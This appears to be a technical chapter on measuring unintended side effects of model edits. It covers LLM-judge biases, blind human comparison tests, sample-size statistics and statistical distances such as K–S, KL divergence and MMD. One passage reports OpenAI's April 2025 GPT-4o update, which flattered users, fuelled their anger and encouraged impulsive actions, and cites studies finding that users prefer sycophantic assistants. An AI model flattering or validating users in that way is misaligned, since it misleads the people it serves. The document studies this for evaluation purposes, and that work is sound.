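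An answer's layout, even its blank lines, may affect a judge model's scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND changed only the layout of answers, or only their wording. On two of three benchmarks, the judges had their lowest average scores on the layout tests. Each test had about ten examples, so this is a reason to check the layout of both models' answers, but not a firm estimate of the effect.

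### Judges related to the tested model

Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour models from their own family. A judge may give a related model high scores because that model is good, so the researchers compared the support that each model received from different judges. A judge from the same family gave a model 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did, probably because it found the related model's text more predictable. On average, the judge gave each token of that text about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent.

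A judge's preference for text from its own model family may not cancel out when it compares a base model with an edited version, even though both belong to that family. The intervention can move the edited model's text away from the family's usual style, and a related judge may then score that text lower because it is less predictable. Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A judge related to the base model could therefore mark the base model's misconceptions as correct and penalise an edited model that no longer has them.

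A judge model can favour its own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names reduced the effect by only about 8 percent. This preference may be too small to affect the conclusion. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards related models, but this didn't change the overall ranking. Using a judge from a different model family is the simplest precaution.

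### A new version of the judge

Researchers sometimes save the base model's scores and compare later edited models with them. If the judge has changed in the meantime, the difference in scores includes the effect of changing the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, replaced the judge while keeping the answers fixed. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised the judge's accuracy on one benchmark from 46 to 62 percent. The MiniMax judges did not reliably improve across successive releases, and the newest still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

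A new prompt can have opposite effects on different judges. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, translated the scoring instructions into the language of the text. On a five-point scale, this raised the average score given by Gemma 3 by 0.83 and lowered the average given by Aya Expanse by 0.32 for the same texts. Researchers should therefore rescore the answers from both the original and changed models after any change to the judge or its prompt.

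### Asking the question both ways

Spohn and colleagues test style judges by asking two opposite questions. The judge rates from 1 to 10 how well a text follows a principle, such as being gentle, and then how well it avoids that principle. The two scores should add up to 11, so a text that gets 8 for following the principle should get 3 for avoiding it. If a judge gives 8 and 7, the scores probably reflect something other than the principle, such as good writing.

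The test measures the average distance of the sums from 11, which should be small, and the correlation between the two scores across many texts, which should be close to −1. Both measures are necessary, because a judge that gives every text a 5 and a 6 has perfect sums but does not distinguish between the texts. The test covered ten principles, including elaborate, casual, persuasive, emotionally neutral and acknowledging uncertainty. GPT-OSS-120B, which Cho and colleagues also used, offered the best balance of consistency and speed.

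The two scores can also be combined:

two-sided score = (follows + 11 − avoids) / 2

If polished writing adds one point to both ratings, the extra points cancel. If we used only the first rating, an edited model whose writing had merely become more polished would appear to have become gentler.

The test checks whether a judge's scores are consistent, but can't establish that they measure the intended trait. A judge that scores exclamation marks as warmth could still pass by giving a cheerful answer 9 for showing warmth and 2 for avoiding it. Researchers can detect this error by changing only the punctuation to see whether the score changes, or by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

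### How errors shrink a difference

For yes-or-no traits, two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of answers with the trait that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of answers without it that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical testing:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

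Suppose a judge detects dismissive answers with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 14 percent of the base model's answers. The true rate of dismissive answers is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or about 5.7 percent, so most of the flagged answers are false alarms.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, its errors shrink any real difference between them to 0.7 of its size (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), but they don't create a difference where there is none. A 10-point rise in the true rate appears as a 7-point rise, from 14 to 21 percent. If the noise stays the same, detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many answers (1/0.7²).

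The correction needs a sample that people have labelled, and that sample adds its own uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the observed rate is 30 percent. A confidence interval 10 points wide then requires about 200 labelled answers, however many others the judge scores. The correction doesn't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that an observed rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the answers.

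### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates for both models, which an intervention can easily change. Suppose unlearning makes answers shorter but no more dismissive, and the judge often mistakes brevity for dismissiveness. Its specificity is still 0.9 for the base model but only 0.8 for the edited one. The true rate is 5.7 percent for both, yet the judge flags 14 percent of the base model's answers and 23.4 percent of the edited model's. Applying the base model's error rates to both increases the false difference from 9.4 points to 13.5.

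Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was even worse. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising Gemma's errors than Qwen's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. A base model and its edited version are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the distortion should usually be smaller, but confirming that requires labelled outputs from both models.

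Researchers often lack such labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labelled pairs did. The paper assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both kinds of pair, which it calls plausible but untested.

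The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each model. The researcher then estimates each model's rate separately:

true rate ≈ human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find 6 percent of the sampled answers dismissive, while the judge flags 24 percent of the sample and 23 percent of all answers. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (23 − 24) = 5 percent. The method, called PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a poor judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

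In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the true difference was 0.3 points, the shared correction gave a clearly negative −8.9, while PPI++ gave −0.9 with an interval from −8.4 to 5.9. An interval that wide is no use for detecting a side effect of 2 or 3 points, so detecting small changes takes a much larger labelled sample. Even a small sample can show whether the judge's errors differ between the two models.

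### Traits that judges score well

Judges do best when the rubric covers something visible in the text. The clearest example is refusing a harmful request, where agreement among Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six judges reached an α of 0.90. The judges agreed moderately on whether a response explains itself, for both kinds of prompt. They did much worse on the safety of advice and on cultural sensitivity, where they had to supply their own standards.

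A precise definition can make a moral question easier to score. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judge models decided whether responses complied with norms of research integrity. They agreed on 96.3 percent of 20,548 responses, with a κ of 0.942. In an audit of 1,000 responses, pairs of people using the same rubric agreed with a κ of 0.85 to 0.89. Both the judge models and the people agreed less often when the prompt disguised the misconduct.

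Defining a trait doesn't always make a judge model's scores reliable, so each trait needs its own check against human ratings. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had judge models rate replies to users with signs of psychosis on seven clinical criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Their agreement with the human consensus ranged from a κ of 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the criterion and the judge.

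Yes-or-no questions also seem more robust than rating scales. The judges that Dev and colleagues tested were steadier on safety labels than on essay grades from 1 to 6. Part of that gap comes from counting only exact matches, since the judges' grades were off by just 0.23 to 0.48 points on average. Random errors of that size average out over many answers, but a consistent error would hide a small side effect or look like one.

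For the tenant's question about the leak, a researcher could therefore replace "Is this good advice?" with "Does the answer recommend telling the landlord?", and "Is it warm?" with "Does it acknowledge that the call may be awkward?" These questions cover less of each trait, but people can quickly check the judge's answers.

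## Blind comparison by people

Besides checking a judge model's scores, people can compare answers from the base model and the edited model themselves, without knowing which is which. The differences they can detect depend heavily on the question they are asked.

### Better, warmer or just different

"Which answer is better?", "Which answer is warmer?" and "Do these answers differ at all?" are separate questions, and each needs its own test.

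In a *preference test*, readers choose the answer they would rather receive. Their votes measure how they value the difference between the answers. For evaluative drift, the votes may mostly measure whether readers share the model's opinion. A reader who would keep quiet about the repaired leak will probably prefer the answer that advises the tenant to do so.

In a *trait test*, readers choose the answer that shows more of a named quality, such as warmth. Food scientists use the same forced choice between two samples to ask about intensity or preference. According to the review *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science*, they use a one-sided test for intensity and a two-sided test for preference. A developer rarely knows whether unlearning has made a model warmer or colder, so a trait test for side effects should usually be two-sided.

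In an *odd-one-out test*, also called a triangle test, each reader gets three answers to the same prompt, two from one model and one from the other, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Readers don't have to say what the difference is, and a random guess is right one time in three. The two answers from the same model must be generated separately, because a reader would immediately spot two copies of the same text. This pair should come from the base model in half of the trials and from the edited model in the other half.

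If a share *s* of readers can tell the difference and the rest guess,

share of correct answers = s + (1 − s)/3

*Flavonoid-Rich Extracts from Lemon and Orange By-Products* tested cookies with added citrus extracts and assumed that 40 percent of people could tell the difference, which would give 60 percent correct answers with lucky guesses included. The test needed only 23 tasters, at least 12 of whom had to answer correctly to show a difference. Small differences require far more people. If 10 percent of readers can tell two models apart, the test needs about 320 independent answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

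*A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) explains that asking "Are these the same or different?" works badly for small differences because people have different thresholds for calling two things different, and each person's threshold changes over time. A forced choice largely avoids this problem.

The measure d′ ("dee prime") describes the size of a difference independently of the test used. It is the distance between the average impressions that two products make, in standard deviations of those impressions. When d′ is 1, people asked which sample has more of a trait choose correctly 76 percent of the time. Under the standard model for these tests, people asked to find the odd one out succeed only 42 percent of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 27 trait votes or 200 odd-one-out answers.

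The smaller the difference between the models, the more votes an odd-one-out test needs relative to a trait test. Suppose readers can correctly order two answers by a trait 59 percent of the time, which matches the average AUC of 0.59 for the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. A trait test needs about 240 votes to detect this difference, and an odd-one-out test needs about 15,000. The odd answer is hard to find because two answers from the same model often differ more from each other than the models differ on average. The odd-one-out test is practical for large changes that nobody can name, but to detect a small change, the researcher needs to know which trait to ask about.

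### An even vote can hide an obvious difference

Suppose an intervention makes every answer less warm, and readers split 50–50 on whether they prefer the new tone or the old one. When asked which answer is warmer, however, every reader picks the base model's. A researcher who ran only the preference test might conclude that nothing had changed.

An even vote could also mean that readers can't tell the answers apart and choose at random. The market researcher Moody separates these cases by showing people the same pair again later in the interview. In his example, 250 people compare two kinds of oatmeal, A and B, and about 55 percent prefer A. On the second tasting, 40 people switch from A to B and 40 from B to A. People who choose at random should repeat their first choice as often as they switch, so Moody doubles the 80 switchers and estimates that 160 of the 250 had no real preference. Of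 the other 90, he estimates that 57 prefer A and 33 prefer B.

The estimate assumes that people with no preference choose at random the second time. Some may switch to be fair to both products, and some may remember their first answer, which is likely with short texts. Switching also doesn't prove that someone missed the difference, because they may have noticed it and not cared. ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* treat an even vote combined with a measurable difference as strong evidence of two groups with opposite tastes. Indifference would produce the same result, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison before drawing that conclusion.

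### How many votes a comparison needs

If a true share *p* of readers prefers one model, the number of independent votes needed to tell that share from 50 percent is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

This is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. The same numbers apply to a trait test.

| True share of votes | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
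| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The 783 votes include only those that favor one model over the other. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, the researcher needs about 1,175 comparisons to get 783 votes.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied a similar formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, six were split 60–40 or closer. The typical pair among those six would need 506 votes for 90 percent power. Lee concludes that results are often inconclusive simply because there are too few votes. Close votes are likely to be even more common between a base model and its edited version.

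Lee suggests estimating the split of votes between the two models from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and calculating the full sample from it. In one example, 56 percent of 50 votes go to one model, which gives a full sample of 731. But the standard error of a share based on 50 votes is 7 points, so the true split could easily be 50–50 or 63–37. It is safer to choose, before collecting any votes, the smallest split that would matter, as the standards organisation ASTM recommends for preference tests of products. Showing that a difference is smaller than that split requires an equivalence test.

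### Repeated readers and prompts

Few studies can recruit a new reader and write a new prompt for every vote. If each reader votes *m* times and each prompt receives *k* votes, the design effect has a term for each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ(reader) + (k − 1)ρ(prompt)

Here ρ(reader) is the correlation between two votes by the same reader on different prompts, and ρ(prompt) is the correlation between two readers' votes on the same prompt. Suppose 40 readers all judge the same 20 pairs of answers, with ρ(reader) = 0.05 and ρ(prompt) = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 39 × 0.1 = 5.85, so the 800 votes give about as much information as 137 independent votes. That is enough to detect a split of about 62–38, but not 55–45.

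With these correlations, even an unlimited number of people reading the same 20 pairs would provide only as much information as 200 independent votes. If the same 40 readers each judged 20 pairs, with a different prompt for each of the 800 votes, they would provide as much information as about 410 independent votes.

Lee found almost no such loss in Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and hardly any prompt appears twice. The same may not be true of a study with a fixed prompt set. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of serial drama, five people read every pair of texts. This produced 480 verdicts in a first round and 675 after an extension, which the researchers treated as repeated observations of 96 and 135 pairs.

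Sometimes the data show that testing the same people repeatedly did little harm. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people each took the same odd-one-out test six times. They were right 42 percent of the time, which implies that they detected the difference in about 13 percent of trials and guessed in the rest. Individual scores varied about as much as they would by chance if everyone had the same ability, so there was little sign that a few skilled tasters produced the result.

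### What a label does to a vote

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how much authorship labels can change judgments of style. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

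| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were identical in all three conditions, but swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Each person gave five verdicts, but the published confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if the verdicts were independent. In the worst case, where each person's five verdicts count as one, the 13.7-point shift is still about 2.6 standard errors, but the slight preference for GPT-4 when the texts had no labels would no longer be significant.

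The models also gave reasons, and these often changed with the labels. In a second experiment, with 14 models as both writers and judges, swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in 32.5 percent of 5,846 cases. One exercise was to write without the letter "e". GPT-4's version used it nine times, yet the models chose that version 64 percent of the time when its label named a human author and 29 percent when the label was correct. People chose it less often under the human label (18 percent) than under the correct one (39 percent), although only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

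These labels contrasted a person with a machine. Labels such as "original model" and "unlearned model" might have a smaller effect, but even a 5-point shift would be as large as many side effects researchers want to detect. Readers should therefore not learn what the intervention was, or even that there was one. In Haverals and Martin's unlabelled condition, neither the instructions nor the screen mentioned AI.

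Hiding the models' names may not be enough if the edited model has a recognisable habit, such as leaving blanks. After a few comparisons, readers can learn to spot it and let their opinion of that model affect how they rate its later answers. Giving each reader only a few pairs reduces this risk. Including some pairs with a planted difference, as *DramaGrow* did, helps check whether readers are paying attention.

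### Readers' ratings of steered emotion

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, tested whether people notice when a model's emotional tone changes. The researchers steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, for 19 prompts. Ten people read all the texts for each prompt in random order. They rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how comprehensible it was. The researchers collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 participants, after excluding 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast.

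The table shows the average rating for the intended emotion without steering and at the highest steering strength. The last three columns give the correlation between people's average ratings and an automatic emotion classifier's scores, the reliability of one reader's rating, and the reliability of the average of ten readers' ratings.

| Emotion | Unsteered | Strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier | Reliability: one reader | Reliability: ten readers |
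|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. One reader's rating is a poor measure of a text, but the average of ten readers' ratings is fairly reliable for the other five emotions. Joy ratings peaked at 4.63, at a steering strength of 0.30, then declined.

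The ratings at a strength of 0.35 overstate what a developer could use, because the writing had deteriorated by then. The text stayed about as comprehensible up to a strength of roughly 0.15. Beyond that, it became harder to understand, most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. The language model that wrote the texts also rated how comprehensible they were, and its ratings began to fall at about the same strength as people's.

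The paper's abstract describes the average correlation of 0.776 with automatic scores as agreement about text quality, but the researchers calculated it from ratings of emotion. Each correlation also compares only eight averages, one for each steering strength. If people's ratings and the classifier's scores both rise steadily with strength, the correlation will be close to 1 even if they differ on many individual texts. The result supports using the classifier to track strong steering, but not to detect a slight change of tone.

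All of this measures an intended change, so it doesn't show how often steering has side effects that people notice. But the ratings of the other emotions do show some side effects. Readers found more disgust and sadness in texts steered towards anger, and more sadness in texts steered towards fear. The classifier also registered the extra disgust in the angry texts, but its scores for unintended emotions mostly stayed flat or fell. This is probably because its scores must add up to 1, so a rise in one leaves less for the others. A researcher looking for emotional side effects should therefore use a separate rating for each emotion.

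### Readers of steered fiction

Free comments can reveal differences that a rating scale misses. *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (Vechtomova, French and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B to write unsettling fiction, using either one steering vector or two at once. For comparison, the researchers prompted the unsteered model to write fragmented, experimental prose. Six people read 16 stories without knowing which method had produced each one.

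On a five-point scale of strangeness, the stories steered with two vectors averaged 3.75, the prompted stories 3.46 and ordinary stories 1.42. The first two scores are close, but readers described the two kinds of story very differently. They pointed to events and statements in the steered stories that made no sense, such as a woman who wore no shoes "because she had not expected to stand". In the prompted stories, they mostly mentioned the lowercase letters, line breaks and rambling.

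The readers also compared four pairs of stories and chose the steered one as stranger in 16 of 24 votes. Even if the votes were independent, random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. The result depended heavily on the prompt. All six readers chose the steered story in two pairs, three did in another, and only one did in the last. Vechtomova and colleagues treat the reader study as a qualitative check, and it is too small to establish more. The study does suggest adding a comment box to a blind test, since two models can get similar scores for different reasons.

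### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had done well in tests with users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong.

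This was a training update, not steering, concept erasure, unlearning or a knowledge edit. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's further training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case therefore doesn't show that targeted edits make models sycophantic, but a developer might check an edit with the same kinds of tests that missed the problem here.

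OpenAI's offline tests, run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

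The A/B tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so the tests partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. If users rate agreement highly, a more sycophantic model will do well in both training and the tests.

Experiments suggest that users often prefer sycophantic assistants. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher than a non-sycophantic model's, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared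 with the 33.3 percent expected from an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. A preference vote can therefore favour evaluative drift. A trait test in which raters answer "Which assistant agrees with the user more readily?" would measure the drift more directly.

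The expert testers were right to be uneasy, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had doubts about an update that turned out to be harmless. The testers also knew they were testing a new model, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. An impression like theirs is a good reason to run a blind trait test. The researcher can turn "it feels off" into a few specific questions and ask other readers to answer them about fresh responses from both models. If 60 percent of votes would pick the new model as more agreeable, about 194 independent votes will probably detect the change. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like these even when A/B tests look good.

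## Statistical distances between two bodies of text

A statistical distance compares a whole collection of text from the base model with one from the edited model and expresses the difference as a number. Judge models and human readers instead assess answers one or two at a time. The differences a statistical distance can detect depend on how it turns text into numbers.

### Countable features

The simplest features are ones that a program can count, such as words per answer, hedges ("might", "perhaps") or first-person pronouns. In the example of the tenant's leak, the base model's answer has 31 words and uses "I" twice, while the cooler answer has 19 words and no "I". The answer with the changed verdict has the same counts as the base model's, because the only change is from "would" to "wouldn't". Counting can therefore detect some stylistic drift but miss a reversal of the advice.

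Other features come from word lists. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) scores texts in psychological and linguistic categories using a dictionary of about 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons. VADER uses a word list and five rules to score sentiment from −1 to 1. Measures of lexical diversity estimate how varied the vocabulary is, but many also depend on the length of the text, so using more than one is safer.

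LIWC's category names can mislead. "Clout", for example, is meant to reflect social rank, and it rises when a writer uses "I" less and "we" and "you" more. If unlearning makes a model address the user as "you" more often, its Clout score may rise even though its answers sound no more authoritative.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

If half of a model's answers become longer and the other half become shorter, the average length may not change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test can detect this because it compares whole distributions. For every value x, it calculates the share of each model's answers that score x or less on the chosen feature. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

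D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F is the share of the base model's answers that have at most a given number of words, and G is the same share for the edited model. D is the largest gap between F and G at any length. Suppose 40 percent of the base model's answers and 55 percent of the edited model's have at most 100 words. If no other length gives a larger gap, D is 0.15.

With n independent texts from each model, D must exceed about 1.36√(2/n) to be significant at the 5 percent level. The threshold is 0.086 for 500 texts and 0.013 for 22,000. If the feature has a bell-shaped distribution, a D of 0.086 corresponds to a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. The test does not account for both models answering the same prompts, so a paired comparison of averages is usually more sensitive to a simple shift.

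In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used the K–S test to detect when a company replaces the model behind an API, the interface through which other programs send prompts to the model. They collected 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. As a check, they split each model's texts in half and compared the halves by how well GPT-2 could predict them. The test found no significant difference between the halves for any of the five models, but it found a significant difference in all four comparisons between different models.

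They then mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so that the two collections in each pair differed in a fixed share of their texts. They tried shares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 percent. The table shows the smallest share at which the test detected the difference in every pair, and "none" means that the test missed at least one pair even at 10 percent.

| Feature | 11,000 texts | 22,000 texts |
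|---|---|---|
| Word count | 4% | 3% |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 5% | 4% |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | 10% | 4% |
| Emotional tone (LIWC) | none | 10% |
| Common verbs (LIWC) | none | 10% |
| Clout (LIWC) | none | none |
| Share of long words | none | none |
| Reading ease | none | none |
| All features, Bonferroni correction | 4% | 3% |

With 22,000 texts, the test on word count also detected a 2 percent difference in 84 percent of the pairs, but it never detected a 1 percent difference. If two collections differ in only 1 percent of their texts, the true D is at most 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.013, so the test would need more texts whichever feature it used.

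Word count had an advantage in this experiment because the newer model's texts were more than twice as long on average. The share of long words failed here, although it had worked well in comparisons across all five models. Since the best feature depends on the models being compared, it makes sense to test several features and correct for the number of tests.

The detection limits are also somewhat optimistic. The two collections in each pair seem to have shared most of their texts, since both published p-values for 1 percent differences are above 0.99, which would be very unusual for independent samples. Independent samples differ more by chance, so a difference would probably have to be larger to be detected reliably.

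A second experiment shows why the p-value is not enough: it doesn't give the direction of a change. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions. They then added "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever" for another 3,000, and a version with "brightest and happiest" for a third set. The sentiment scores of all three sets differed significantly. But the average fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the gloomy instruction and to 0.48 with the cheerful one, so both made the reviews more negative. From the p-values alone, a reader would probably have assumed that the cheerful instruction made them more positive.

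### Movement in attributes that nobody asked to change

Features can also serve as coordinates. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, describe each text by its reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. When a user asks a model to rewrite a text, the request corresponds to a movement in this space. The researchers compare it with the movement that the model actually makes:

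miscalibration = error along the requested direction / requested movement

orthogonality = movement at right angles to the request / total movement

Suppose a user wants a text's reading difficulty to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and its formality to stay at 0.4. The model's version has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.2, so the orthogonality is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.71.

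Chang and colleagues tested models on 64 texts with 32 requests each. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which means it moved the text about as far in directions nobody had requested as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it also tended to make it more formal. Requests for harder but less formal text produced larger errors than requests for harder and more formal text.

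These changes came from prompts, but the same geometry works for an edited model. If a developer adds a steering vector to make text simpler, the change in reading difficulty is the target effect and any change in the other attributes is a side effect. Unlearning is not supposed to change any of the four, so any change is a side effect. Researchers should average the changes over many prompts before calculating a distance. Distances are never negative, so random variation between individual answers would otherwise not cancel out and would look like a side effect.

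Low orthogonality can also mean that the model did very little. In a simpler test that covered only difficulty and formality, Llama 3.1 8B copied the original text in 13.2 percent of cases, which avoids all side effects. When Chang and colleagues trained the model only to keep orthogonality low, its average orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Side effects therefore need to be reported together with the target effect.

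### Differences in token probabilities

A researcher with access to both models' token probabilities can compare these directly. Both models read the same text, and at each position a program compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. The usual measure is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(edited ‖ base) = Σ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/P(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the base model and the edited model give to token t. The result is in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

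Suppose that at one position the edited model doubles the probability of a hedge such as "perhaps" from 2 to 4 percent. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is

0.04 ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.008 nats

At another position, the probability of a token that starts a bulleted list rises from 50 to 90 percent:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

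The one change in layout adds as much divergence as 46 positions where the hedge has doubled. If an answer has ten of these hedge positions and one list position, the list accounts for 82 percent of the divergence. An average over all tokens can therefore mostly measure layout, even if users care more about the hedging. Averaging separately over positions where a layout token is likely makes the smaller changes easier to see.

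The order of the two models matters. With the base model first, the same changes give 0.006 and 0.51 nats. As Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, the divergence can also be infinite. This happens when one model can produce a token that has zero probability under the other. Common decoding settings can cause this because they set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. The researcher can avoid the problem by using the original probabilities or the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each model with the average of the two. It is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

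Token probabilities respond to very small changes in a model, but also to changes in the software and hardware running it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same model's probabilities varied slightly across different software and graphics chips. KL divergence therefore has a noise floor above zero, even between identical models, unless both run in the same environment.

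### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) requires only the models' answers. If two models write alike, an answer from one should be as similar to the other model's answers as to further answers from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define the distance as

MMD = E[k(base, base′)] + E[k(edited, edited′)] − 2E[k(base, edited)]

Here E stands for an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the *kernel* k is a formula for how similar two answers are. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two of the base model's answers, 0.34 between two of the edited model's answers, and 0.28 between an answer from one model and an answer from the other. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08.

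The researcher can use a permutation test to check whether a distance of 0.08 could be due to chance. A program pools both models' answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance, repeating the split many times. If the models don't differ, the original grouping is equivalent to a random one. If 9 of 999 random groupings produce a distance of at least 0.08, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

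The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If the kernel compares only whether answers are correct, the test becomes a comparison of accuracy. A kernel that gives 1 to identical answers and 0 to all others can in principle detect any difference, but the test would need an enormous sample because long answers are almost never identical.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With this kernel, apart from a constant factor, the distance for one prompt is

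MMD = Σ (P(i,t) − Q(i,t))²

where P(i,t) and Q(i,t) are the shares of the base and edited models' answers that have token t at position i, and the sum runs over all positions and tokens. Squaring makes large changes count even more than they do in KL divergence. In the earlier example, the doubled hedge contributes 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, and the layout change contributes 2 × 0.4², or 0.32, which is 400 times as much.

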